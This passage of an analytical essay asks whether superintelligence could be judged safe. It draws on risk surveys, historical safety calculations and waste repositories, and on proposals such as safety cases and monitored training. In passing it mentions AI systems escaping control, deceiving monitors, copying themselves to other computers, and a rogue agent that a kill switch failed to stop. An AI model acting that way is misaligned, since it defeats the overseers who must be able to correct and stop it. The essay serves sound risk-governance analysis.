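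Most published surveys ask when advanced AI will arrive, and an arrival date is not evidence about whether it will be safe. Sarma and colleagues report that prediction markets and models based on computing power put it in the 2030s, earlier than the 2047 median from the 2023 survey of researchers, while some leaders of AI companies expect it within one to four years. All these methods have moved towards earlier dates, which Sarma and colleagues consider a stronger signal because the methods are independent. Their independence is doubtful, because survey respondents, traders and modellers all see the same product launches and benchmark results. Some of the agreement may therefore come from this shared information.

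Researchers' estimates of AI risk also depend on how the question is worded. The same 2023 survey covered 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. When asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", the median respondent said 5%. A different group was asked how likely the same outcome was to result from people being unable to control the AI. Their median was 10%, although a narrower event can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it. Depending on the question, between 38% (the figure Scher and colleagues cite) and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

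Long discussion does not necessarily lead to agreement. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 people, including experts and "superforecasters" (people with unusually good records on short-term questions), debate risks of human extinction for months. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The participants' estimates barely converged during the debate. AI has changed a great deal since then, so these figures are more useful for showing the size of the disagreement than as current estimates.

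These questions covered AI in general, whatever safeguards developers might use, rather than safety in the sense of the superintelligence statement. A respondent could answer 10% because the technology looks uncontrollable or because companies look careless, and only the second is a reason to expect better safeguards to help. A useful survey would specify every term of the safety condition except the probability, have respondents estimate that probability, and then repeat the question with one safeguard changed.

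The result also depends on how the panel's answers are combined. If half a panel says 0.1% and the other half says 20%, the ordinary average is about 10%, but the geometric mean, which is the square root of the two numbers multiplied together, is 1.4%. The ordinary average is at the limit that Scher and colleagues call unacceptable, and the geometric mean is far below it. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in an essay contest, Bates gives a best estimate of about 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI. He argues that averages mislead when the uncertain quantities span several orders of magnitude. His argument is reasonable for describing a typical case, but a government deciding how much harm to expect has good reason to use the ordinary average, in which the highest answers count most.

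### The dispute over extinction probabilities

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not act on such numbers. An estimate can come from the frequency of similar events or from a well-tested theory. Scientists can use both for asteroid impacts, because craters record past impacts and the laws of motion are well tested. Neither is available for extinction by AI, so the estimates rest on forecasters' opinions. The essay's subtitle calls this "pseudo-quantification", because a number makes a guess look like a measurement. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that would be worthwhile across a wide range of possible risks.

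A good forecasting record on ordinary questions is weak evidence of skill with rare disasters. One forecaster might give a 1% chance to each of 100 unrelated disasters, and another might give each 0.1%. The probability that none of them happens is 37% by the first forecaster's estimates and 90% by the second's. If none happens, that result is only about 2.5 times as likely under the second forecaster's estimates, although the two forecasters' estimates for each disaster differ by a factor of ten. Forecasts of human extinction can't have even this kind of record, because nobody would be left to score them if it happened.

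Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that probabilities are useful for policy even when events are rare or unique. She discloses that she works at Metaculus, a forecasting platform. Stating a number makes a belief precise enough to criticise, and over time shows who forecasts AI progress well. This works for questions that resolve within a few years, such as whether an AI agent will break out of a test network. It works much less well for extinction, unless someone shows that people who forecast short-term questions well also forecast extinction risk well.

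Refusing to estimate the risk doesn't remove it from the decision, because a government that allows or bans superintelligence is still acting as if it had judged whether the risk is tolerable. Narayanan and Kapoor make such a judgement themselves when they write that restrictive policies are likely to increase the risk. If nobody can estimate the risk well enough to justify a ban, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident that a ban would make it worse.

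Defenders of AI risk estimates also point out that climate assessments rely on judgement, which Sherwood and colleagues call unavoidable. But climate scientists have a great deal of evidence to check their judgements against. Marvel and Webb imagine two experts who start with different beliefs about λ and nearly agree once they take the evidence into account. A third is so sure of an extreme value that the evidence hardly changes his mind. Marvel and Webb recommend weighting experts by how well their starting beliefs predicted the evidence, which would leave the third with little influence. For extinction from AI, there is almost no evidence to weight experts by, so it is hard to tell open-minded experts from stubborn ones.

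How precise an estimate needs to be also depends on the decision. In a comment on the newsletter of the AI critic Gary Marcus, a researcher proposes identifying the thresholds at which a decision would change before estimating the risk. If the 2022 figures applied to a particular system and its safeguards, the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% would both fall below a limit of 10% and both exceed a limit of 0.1%, so the eightfold disagreement would not affect the decision in either case. With a limit of 1%, only the experts' figure would exceed it, and neither group has a record on extinction that could show which of them to believe.

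## Past cases in which calculation declared something untried safe

Nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction, but scientists have several times had to decide whether something untried could cause a disaster. In the best-known cases, they asked whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere, whether a particle collider could destroy the Earth, and whether buried nuclear waste could poison people hundreds of thousands of years from now.

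### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

In 1942, while helping to plan the first atomic bomb, the physicist Edward Teller wondered whether its heat could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If that released enough energy to fuse neighbouring nuclei, the reaction might spread around the world. According to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Teller took the problem to other physicists, including Hans Bethe, who headed the bomb project's theoretical division. They concluded that it would not happen, and the first test went ahead in July 1945. A year later Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the argument in full.

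The three physicists compared the energy that burning air would gain from fusion with the energy it would lose as radiation. Burning can spread only if the gains at least equal the losses. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists assumed that the nuclei reacted as often as their size allowed, and that all the energy stayed where it was released. Even with these assumptions, the losses "always overcompensate the gains", according to the abstract quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

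The margin was smallest above 100 billion degrees, where energy losses were only about 1.6 times energy gains. But heating enough air to that temperature would have required the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of bomb material, and the first bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium. Another kind of energy loss would also have become important in such a large volume of hot air.

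Konopinski, Marvin and Teller still asked for more research, because their argument was complicated and had little experimental support. They could not entirely exclude some other way for the air to burn. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, physicists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, studied the question again and found that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain such a reaction. In 1945, however, the people building the bomb had made the calculation, checked it and acted on it in secret.

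In a popular story, Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the Manhattan Project, set a limit on the acceptable probability of ignition. The novelist Pearl Buck wrote in 1959 about a conversation in which he said it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* reports that Compton would proceed only if the chance was below three in a million. Scientific American gives the figure as slightly less than one in three million, which is about nine times stricter. Bethe rejected the whole idea and insisted that ignition was impossible, not just improbable. The 1946 report partly supports him, because it gives a ratio of losses to gains and no probability.

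### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. It produced 15 megatons. Its designers had expected 6 to 7, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, or 5 to 6, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*.

About 40% of the lithium in the fuel was lithium-6, which turns into tritium when a neutron hits it. Tritium fuses easily and supplies much of the explosion's energy. The designers treated the rest of the lithium, nearly all of it lithium-7, as inert. But the very fast neutrons in the explosion split lithium-7 as well, which made more tritium and left a neutron free to continue the reaction.

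Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles. It irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. The weapons programme that made the prediction also decided to run the test, and the explosion revealed the mistake.

Both groups of physicists knew too little about a nuclear reaction. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller assumed that the reaction they were studying happened as often as it possibly could, while the designers of Castle Bravo left a reaction out of their model. Varying the numbers in the Bravo model would not have exposed the error, because none of them represented the missing reaction.

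### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, use Castle Bravo as an example of a faulty model. An argument can also fail because its underlying theory is wrong. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, but he didn't know about radioactivity, which heats the planet from within. Or someone can get the arithmetic wrong. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another required metric ones.

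A calculated risk is therefore the risk of catastrophe if the argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. The probability that matters for a decision is then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion, and there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is flawed. The overall risk depends on how likely the catastrophe would be in that case:

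| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall chance |
|---|---|
| One in a billion | One in a billion |
| One in a million | About one in 500 million |
| One in a thousand | About one in a million |
| 1% | About one in 100,000 |
| 10% | About one in 10,000 |
| 50% | About one in 2,000 |

From the third row down, nearly all the risk comes from the possibility of a flaw, so lowering the calculated figure makes almost no difference. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, once spoke of disaster probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Replacing one in a billion with that number would leave the bottom four rows almost unchanged.

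Arguments may fail more often than one time in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis which estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every journal faced as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff, who also have good reason to be careful, get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong.

When a calculation gives a moderate estimate of risk, a flaw in it could just as well mean that the true risk is lower as that it is higher. But when the estimate is one in a billion, the true risk could be much higher and only very slightly lower. One objection to the formula is that it would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no more reason to fear dropping the pencil than holding on to it.

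A second argument for safety helps if it is independent of the first. If each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, both are flawed only one time in a million. If the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand when all the arguments are flawed, adding the second argument reduces the chance of flawed arguments and a catastrophe occurring together from one in a million to one in a billion. The reduction is much smaller if the two arguments share a weakness.

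The formula also shows how reliable an argument that superintelligence is safe would have to be. If the chance of catastrophe is 10% when the argument is flawed, and the permitted probability p is 0.1%, the argument can have at most a 1% chance of being flawed. If p is one in a million, the limit is one in 100,000, a hundred times lower than the figure Ord and colleagues thought optimistic for published research.

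### Cosmic rays and the Large Hadron Collider

CERN built the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva to collide protons at higher energies than any earlier machine. Critics feared that the collisions might make a tiny black hole that would slowly consume the Earth. They also feared "strangelets", hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert everything they touched. Shortly before the machine started in 2008, CERN commissioned a safety review.

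Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, did not need to predict exactly what the machine would make, because nature had already run similar experiments. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, hit the atmosphere all the time. When a proton of energy E strikes a stationary proton of mass m, the energy available to make new particles is about √(2Em), with the mass in energy units. For a cosmic ray of 100 million gigaelectronvolts (GeV), that is

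√(2 × 10⁸ × 0.94) ≈ 13,700 GeV

The LHC's design called for two beams of 7,000 GeV each, or 14,000 GeV in total. Astronomers have measured how often cosmic rays of at least this energy arrive, so the number that have struck the Earth in 4.5 billion years is roughly

5 × 10⁻¹⁴ per cm² per second × 5 × 10¹⁸ cm² × 1.4 × 10¹⁷ seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10²²

About 2 × 10¹⁷ collisions were expected in the LHC's two largest detectors over their lifetimes. The Earth has already survived more than 100,000 times as many cosmic-ray collisions of at least the same energy.

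This argument had a gap, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray would keep most of the ray's speed and might fly straight through the Earth, whereas one made by two opposing beams could be slow enough to stay. Ellis and colleagues replied that the Earth would stop any black hole with an electric charge. For neutral black holes, they used evidence from white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop them. If such black holes could grow quickly enough to threaten the Earth, they would have destroyed white dwarfs that astronomers can still see.

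Four of the five reviewers worked at CERN, which made the decision to start the machine. One of the four, Michelangelo Mangano, had co-written the detailed study of black holes on which the review relied, so the review was not an independent check of that study. A legal critique, *The Black Hole Case* (2009), points out that CERN's previous safety report, in 2003, had relied on black holes evaporating, and that the 2008 review shifted to an argument based on cosmic rays. A CERN policy committee later called the new argument "proof".

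The LHC has since run for years without harming the planet, but this is little evidence of how good the safety argument was, because nobody could have recorded the opposite result. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom had found the same problem in 2005 in the safety case for an earlier American collider. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it looks, because people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Their corrected calculation put the risk below one in a trillion a year, but the collider had already run for five years on the flawed argument. Evidence from white dwarfs doesn't have this problem, because astronomers could be alive to discover that white dwarfs were missing.

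Ord and colleagues praised the LHC safety argument for having several layers. Black holes should evaporate. If they don't, they should keep an electric charge and stop inside the Earth, which has survived them. If they are also neutral, the survival of white dwarfs rules out the dangerous kinds. But Ord and colleagues did not think the review should have settled the matter. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths for the sake of the LHC, then with 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the chance of destroying the Earth would have to be below about 1.5 in ten million. If there were a one-in-10,000 chance that the argument was flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and nobody had argued that it was.

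### Nuclear waste and the million-year standard

Regulators who license nuclear waste repositories have a task much more like the one in the superintelligence statement. Before anyone uses a repository, they have to decide whether it will stay safe for longer than all of human history, and they can refuse permission.

The applicant lists everything that might affect the waste, such as corrosion, earthquakes, ice ages and people drilling for water. Engineers build scenarios from the list and run models of how the containers would fail, how water would carry radioactive atoms through the rock, and how much radiation people would receive. The regulator then compares that dose with a legal limit.

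Radioactive decay makes the problem more manageable. Half of any amount of plutonium-239 decays in 24,100 years, so only about 6% is left after 100,000 years. Some substances last far longer, such as iodine-129, of which about 96% is left after a million years. For those substances, safety depends on any leak being small and slow.

The US Environmental Protection Agency first set a dose limit for Yucca Mountain in Nevada that applied for 10,000 years. A federal court struck down that cut-off in 2004 because Congress had told the agency to follow the advice of the National Academy of Sciences. The academy's experts had found no scientific reason to stop at 10,000 years and thought that assessment was feasible for about a million. In 2008 the agency set a limit of 15 millirem a year for the first 10,000 years and 100 millirem a year from then up to a million years. Americans receive roughly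 300 millirem a year from natural sources.

Nobody can say who will live near Yucca Mountain in 500,000 years, so the rule specifies a hypothetical person who lives much as people in the nearby Amargosa Valley do now and drinks two litres of local well water a day. The applicant may not speculate about changes in society or medicine. This replaces an impossible prediction with a projection that if people live like this, their radiation dose will stay below the limit. The Environmental Protection Agency chose the conditions and the limit, and scientists only had to calculate the dose.

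The applicant may also ignore events with less than a one in 100 million chance of happening in a given year. Over 10,000 years that is a negligible risk, but over a million years an event just under the threshold has nearly a 1% chance of happening. The agency did require the longer assessment to include earthquakes, volcanic activity, climate change and corrosion.

The US Department of Energy applied for a licence in 2008. It calculated that the average dose would peak at about 0.24 millirem a year in the first 10,000 years and about 2 millirem a year after that, well under both limits. Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a separate agency, finished their own evaluation in 2015. They accepted the case for long-term safety but did not recommend authorising construction, partly because the department lacked the necessary land and water rights. By then the Obama administration had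 abandoned the project, mainly for political reasons.

Field research had already cast doubt on one part of the safety case. In 1996 scientists reported finding chlorine-36 from 1950s bomb tests in rock at the depth of the planned repository. If they were right, some rainwater had travelled down in about 50 years, much faster than expected. Later studies did not settle the question. The design also relied on titanium shields to keep water off the containers. Workers would install the shields only when they closed the site, perhaps a century after it opened, and Nevada objected that the calculation simply assumed a later generation would pay for them. That part of the safety case depended on what people would do, so a better model of the rock could not have supported it.

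### Finland's Onkalo repository

Finland went further on 22 October 2026, when its government granted an operating licence for Onkalo, a repository on the west coast, 22 years after work began at the site, according to eNCA's *Finland grants licence for world's first nuclear waste repository* (2026). World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026) more exactly calls it the first operating licence for a repository for used nuclear fuel. The operator, Posiva, belongs to the two companies that run Finland's nuclear power stations.

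Posiva will seal the fuel in iron canisters with a copper shell five centimetres thick and lower them about 430 metres into the bedrock. Bentonite, a clay that swells when wet, will fill the space around each canister. The copper resists corrosion, the iron bears the weight, the clay cushions the canister and protects it from flowing groundwater, and the rock isolates everything from the surface. ABC Color's *Finlandia autoriza la apertura del primer almacén permanente de residuos nucleares* (2026) reports the company's claim that this system will contain the radiation for at least 100,000 years.

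The safety case does not depend on every barrier working. In the 2012 version, Posiva assumed that one canister was buried with a hole that inspectors had missed, and calculated what would escape. For the first several thousand years, Finnish rules limit the dose to the most exposed people. After that, they limit how much of each group of radioactive substances may leave the repository, because the behaviour of rock and metal is easier to project than people's habits.

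The licensing process gave Finland several chances to stop. NS Energy's *Spent Nuclear Fuel* explains that the government's approval in principle, which parliament ratified in 2001, was conditional on Posiva confirming its surface surveys with measurements at the depth where the canisters would lie. Posiva dug a research tunnel to take these measurements and used the results to develop a method for deciding which parts of the rock were suitable.

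The government could grant the operating licence only if STUK, the Finnish nuclear safety authority, supported it. Posiva applied at the end of 2021, and the ministry wanted STUK's opinion by the end of 2023. STUK missed that deadline, and the ministry extended it three times. STUK's *Käytetyn ydinpolttoaineen loppusijoitus voi alkaa, kun se tiedetään turvalliseksi*, a press release from December 2025, explains part of the delay. Posiva had switched to a different clay and still had to show how the change would affect safety over tens of thousands of years.

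STUK, Finland's nuclear regulator, approved the used fuel repository on 4 August 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Finnish regulator gives positive decision on used fuel repository* (2026). The approval had to cover a particular design, and Posiva had altered that design with a seemingly minor change of clay. AI developers change their systems far more often than Posiva changed its design.

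OKDIARIO's *Nadie lo había hecho antes* (2026) reports that the licence runs to the end of 2070 and covers up to 6,500 tonnes of uranium in about 3,300 canisters. Posiva plans to bury no more than 60 canisters a year and expects to continue into the 2120s, so it will need further permission long before it finishes. According to Mediafax's *O țară UE dă undă verde primului depozit geologic din lume* (2026), Posiva cannot start until STUK confirms in a separate decision that the finished plant meets every requirement for operation. Posiva still has to complete its final tests and has given no opening date.

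Researchers at Sweden's Royal Institute of Technology have disputed part of the evidence, arguing that copper corrodes even in water without oxygen, which would shorten the canisters' lives. In 2018 a Swedish court cited uncertainty about corrosion when it advised against a similar repository, but the government approved that project in 2022.

Onkalo holds no fuel yet, so the outcome is unknown, and nobody alive today will learn most of it. A repository in New Mexico for waste from the US weapons programme opened in 1999, based on an assessment that it would be safe for 10,000 years. In 2014 a drum burst underground and contaminated more than 20 workers, because staff at Los Alamos had packed it with an organic cat litter that reacted with the waste. The repository closed for almost three years. It had failed in its fifteenth year because people did not follow the conditions for its safe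 operation, though the accident did not refute the long-term model.

### Physical laws, natural records and design limits

The sound judgements relied on a limit to the danger that held even where knowledge was poor. For the risk of igniting the atmosphere, a physical law set that limit. Burning air cannot spread if it loses energy faster than it gains it, and the physicists could show that the losses would be greater even if they exaggerated the gains. Castle Bravo's designers used the same laws to calculate the most likely yield instead of the largest possible one.

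The LHC reviewers could rely on a natural record of collisions at the same or higher energies. The natural record for nuclear waste repositories is more modest. About two billion years ago, uranium deposits at Oklo in Gabon became natural nuclear reactors, and much of the waste they produced has moved only a short distance since. That is encouraging, though the rock at Oklo differs from the rock in Finland.

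A repository also has enforceable design limits, since an inspector can count canisters and measure the thickness of the copper. Less than 2% of the planned canisters go in each year, so a fault that appears early affects only a few of them. The waste can't multiply, and it doesn't respond to attempts to contain it.

AI has no close equivalent of the first two. Physics limits how much arithmetic a given amount of electricity can power, but no known law connects an amount of arithmetic to a maximum amount of harm. The nearest thing to a natural record may be our own species, a new kind of intelligence that outstripped the others. Stuart Russell calls this the "gorilla problem", because gorillas now survive only if humans let them.

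Design limits are more promising. Inspectors could check chips and data centres to enforce a ceiling on training runs, such as the 10²⁴ operations that Scher and colleagues propose. The ceiling would keep AI within or near the range that researchers have already observed, so it could support a judgement that systems below it are safe, but not a judgement about superintelligence.

### Tegmark's Compton constant

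In May 2025 Tegmark told the Guardian that AI companies should follow the example of the bomb physicists and calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that people will lose control of superintelligence. He wanted companies to state this probability as a percentage instead of saying that they feel good about it. His own estimate was about 90%. He hoped that if several companies arrived at similar figures, governments would find the political will to agree on safety rules.

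To calculate the constant, a company would have to specify its system, the safeguards and the period, then find an equation that turns them into a probability of losing control. The oversight curves that Tegmark and his colleagues fitted come closest, but they are based on games between language models. The company would also have to account for its competitors' systems. If ten companies each ran a system and correctly published a 1% chance of it escaping control, and the chances were independent, the probability that at least one system escaped would be 9.6%.

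The name "Compton constant" is unfortunate because the probability changes with the safeguards. Also, in Buck's account, Compton's figure was the highest risk he would accept, whereas Tegmark wants an estimate of the risk to compare with such a limit. The physicists' actual calculation compared energy losses with gains, and AI researchers have no such quantities to compare.

Companies would also be assessing their own products. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) recalls that NASA's managers said they aimed for a one-in-100,000 risk of losing a space shuttle, while engineers put the risk at about one in 100. The shuttles flew 135 missions and NASA lost two of them with their crews, so the engineers were much closer. Price thinks new risks should be estimated even if the numbers are rough, because every such assessment relies partly on expert judgement. He suggests the accident rate of commercial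 aviation, about one in ten million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a threat to the whole species.

Ord and colleagues' formula suggests that a high Compton constant would deserve more trust than a low one. Suppose a company calculates 90%, and there is an even chance that its argument is flawed. The overall risk is still at least 45%, far above any limit anyone has proposed. Now suppose it calculates one in a million, with only a 10% chance that the argument is flawed and a 10% chance of disaster if it is. The overall risk is about 1%, ten thousand times the calculated figure. A calculation like this could therefore justify stopping long before it could justify going ahead.

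An AI company could make a flaw in its argument less likely by letting others criticize it. Ord and colleagues recommend that one team estimate the risk and another try to demonstrate a danger, with repeated rounds of criticism between them. If the company published its reasoning along with its percentage estimate of the risk, outsiders could act as the second team and might notice something it had left out before anyone ran the test.

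## Turning a conditional projection into a safety verdict

Even an error-free model would support a warning more readily than a finding of safety. Scientists can justify a warning against a course of action with one plausible scenario in which it leads to an unacceptable outcome. Before calling it safe, they need acceptable outcomes in every plausible scenario, reason to think they haven't missed any, and assurance that the conditions they assumed will hold.

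### One model and four scenarios

Suppose researchers had a model that could fill in the last column of the superintelligence table, and it gave these invented results for four of the scenarios. The permitted probability, p, is 1%.

| Scenario | Chance of lasting loss of control |
|---|---|
| Paced: slower growth, and outside testers can halt training | 0.1% |
| Guarded race: fast growth, and outside testers can halt training | 0.5% |
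| Race: fast growth, and each company tests its own systems | 3% |
| Opaque race: as Race, but nobody can read the systems' reasoning | 12% |

These results support a warning that if companies race and test their own systems, the risk is at least three times the limit. Critics could argue that the Race scenario is implausible, as the CMIP7 organisers did with SSP5-8.5, or that the model exaggerates the danger. But a fifth scenario that the researchers had missed wouldn't weaken the warning, because the result for Race would stay the same.

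Now suppose governments ban both unguarded races. The two remaining scenarios are within the limit, so it is tempting to call the result safe. But companies might give up outside testing and readable reasoning under pressure from competitors. If there is a 10% chance that Guarded race turns into Opaque race, the overall risk is

0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 12% = 1.65%

To bring the risk below 1%, the chance of such a lapse has to be below about 4%. A model of AI systems can't be used to estimate that chance, because it depends on how companies and inspectors behave.

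The list may also be incomplete. Thieves might copy a system's parameters and run it without safeguards. If the chance of such a theft is 5%, and a stolen system has a 20% chance of escaping control for good, theft alone uses up the whole 1%.

Climate projections also support warnings more easily than assurances of safety. The High scenario, with 3.3°C of warming in 2100, is enough to warn a government that wants to stay below 2°C. But none of the seven CMIP7 scenarios offers a 95% chance of staying below 2°C in 2100. Even Very Low, the scenario with the fastest emissions cuts, has a range reaching 2.5°C.

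### Looking for missing scenarios

Researchers can't list the scenarios they haven't thought of, but they can roughly estimate how many there are. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark the fish they catch, put them back, and see how many of the next catch have marks.

Suppose one team lists 40 ways a system might escape control, and a second team, working separately, lists 30, of which 24 are also on the first team's list. The second team therefore found 60% of the ways the first team listed. If it also found 60% of all possible ways, the total is 30/0.6, or 50. Together the teams listed 46, so about four are missing from both lists.

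That estimate is probably too low. Researchers who have read the same papers tend to find the same obvious routes and miss the same obscure ones, which inflates the overlap. The method also doesn't measure how dangerous the missing routes are. And a superintelligent system might find a route that no human team would think of, however many took part.

A limit that covers every scenario, listed or not, would be much better. Energy losses provided such a limit when physicists studied whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Nobody knows of one for AI, so researchers and companies have instead proposed narrowing the safety verdict, approving small steps, and proving safety mathematically.

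### Limiting the system and its use

If regulators can enforce the conditions in a projection, they don't have to predict whether people will keep to them. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) suggest that developers could make an AI system less dangerous by limiting its knowledge to one field, narrowing the range of actions it can take, or preventing it from planning far ahead. Each limit rules out some scenarios. A system that knows only protein chemistry is unlikely to persuade a guard to open a door, and one that plans only an hour ahead can't spend months winning people's trust.

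Limits on capability need inspectors. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, nobody could keep more computing power outside a monitored site than 16 Nvidia H100 chips provide, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would at first have ongoing physical access to the chips at monitored sites.

But training methods improve, so the same amount of computing produces a more capable system each year. If the computing needed for a given result fell by two-thirds each year, a training run of 10²⁴ operations three years from now would match one of 2.7 × 10²⁵ today. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict some research into better methods, though such research is much harder to inspect than a data center.

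A limit on perplexity would avoid that problem, because perplexity measures the finished model however its developer trained it. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ and has decided to publish its own figures over time. However, a model could gain a dangerous skill without its perplexity changing much. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first threshold would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does. That is a sensible place to start, since a stop rule is useless if nobody can tell when to apply it.

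Limits on use may be the hardest to maintain. Zvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, expects people to turn AI tools into agents and to remove human supervisors who no longer contribute anything. A company that has a person approve every step will work more slowly than a competitor that doesn't, so these limits would need enforcement too.

These limits could support a safety verdict, but mostly for systems that are not superintelligent. A system confined to protein chemistry, for example, does not outperform people at essentially all cognitive tasks.

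### Approving small steps

Regulators could also approve one small increase in capability at a time, each close to what testers have already observed, and decide beforehand what would make them stop. OpenAI did something like this in August 2026. *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the company held back its largest planned training run while it trained and tested smaller models to gather evidence about their behaviour.

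OpenAI also set a rule for pausing. Its monitoring system, which adds an estimated 20% to the computing it covers, aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Together, these steps could take an hour. That may be quick enough for a model whose behaviour worsens gradually over a long training run, but it would be too slow for an agent that needed five minutes to copy itself to another company's computers.

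Limited deployment can reveal failures that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving staff limited access to a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in new ways that the existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, designed new tests from the failures, improved the monitoring and then restored limited access. The company regards this as support for releasing systems gradually. It also shows that the tests done before staff got access were inadequate, which did little damage only because the failures were recoverable.

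David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI, resigned over this approach. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, he argues that a company that fixes problems only after they emerge guarantees failures. He wants AI developers to learn from nuclear engineering and aviation, where several safeguards have to fail before anyone gets hurt. He also cites an incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent, so developers need to test the shutdown mechanism as well as the system.

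The risks of the steps also add up. If each of 50 steps has a 0.1% chance of an unrecoverable failure, the whole sequence has about a 4.9% chance of one. To keep the total below 1%, the risk at each step has to stay below about 0.02%. Showing this by the 3/n rule takes about 15,000 independent trials of each step with no failures.

A step that looks small on one measure may be large on another. An engineer who loads a bridge one tonne at a time is measuring the quantity that will make it fail. AI developers can increase computing power by 10% at a time, but they don't know whether a model's ability to deceive a monitor grows at the same rate.

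### Proofs and probability bounds

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues proposed a more ambitious approach. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then checks the system against both and produces either a proof that the system will meet the specification or an upper limit on the probability that it won't.

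Engineers can already do this for simple systems. On a small railway, the world model is the track layout and the possible positions of the trains, and the specification is that two trains never occupy the same section of track. A computer can check every combination of train positions and signals, which covers every scenario in the model.

But the proof only covers what is in the model, so it can't guarantee that a landslide won't block the track. A world model for superintelligence would have to include computer networks, laboratories, markets and people who can be persuaded. Researchers would have to validate it against past events and test it outside the range of those events, much as climate scientists test climate models. If there were a 1% chance that the world model omitted something important, a one-in-a-million bound would give little reassurance, as the argument-failure formula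 shows.

Bengio and colleagues propose having an AI system, which they call Scientist AI, learn the world model. It would have no goals and would explain observations and estimate probabilities instead of acting. One component would generate theories that might explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Before an AI agent took an action, Scientist AI could estimate the chance of harm and block the action if that chance was too high.

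Its estimates would take account of uncertainty about which theory is right. Suppose Scientist AI gives 90% weight to a theory on which an action has a 0.1% chance of causing harm, and 10% to a theory on which the chance is 20%. The combined estimate is

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.09%

so a 1% limit would block the action, although the favoured theory considers it safe. Such caution would be valuable, provided that the dangerous theory was among those the system considered.

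Predictions can also influence events, so Bengio and colleagues would have Scientist AI make its predictions about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or has no effect. They also argue that more computing power would make it safer by bringing it closer to the single best solution to its training objective. But a system can be very close to the best solution for its training data and still be wrong about situations unlike anything in the data. They propose a research plan, and nobody has yet shown that a system built this way stays free of goals at superhuman ability.

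The limit for each action would also have to be very strict, because small risks add up when an agent takes millions of actions.

Anthropic's researchers think a mathematical guarantee of safety in the real world is probably infeasible. They would accept a clear argument that others can check, ideally one that puts an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe.

### Safety cases and OpenAI's proposal

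Such an argument is a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) notes that safety cases are already common in aviation and nuclear power. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case to a given context, so it is a conditional claim by design, and its writer has to state the conditions.

The writer begins with the main claim and divides it into smaller ones that evidence can support. For a training run, the main claim might be that the model will not do serious damage outside the company. For such damage to happen, the model must attempt something harmful, the containment must fail and the monitoring must miss it. If the chances of these three events are 5%, 5% and 10%, and the events are independent, the combined chance is 0.025%. If any model that can break the containment can also evade the monitoring, the combined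 chance is 0.25%, ten times higher. Writing out the argument this way lets a critic find and challenge the assumption of independence.

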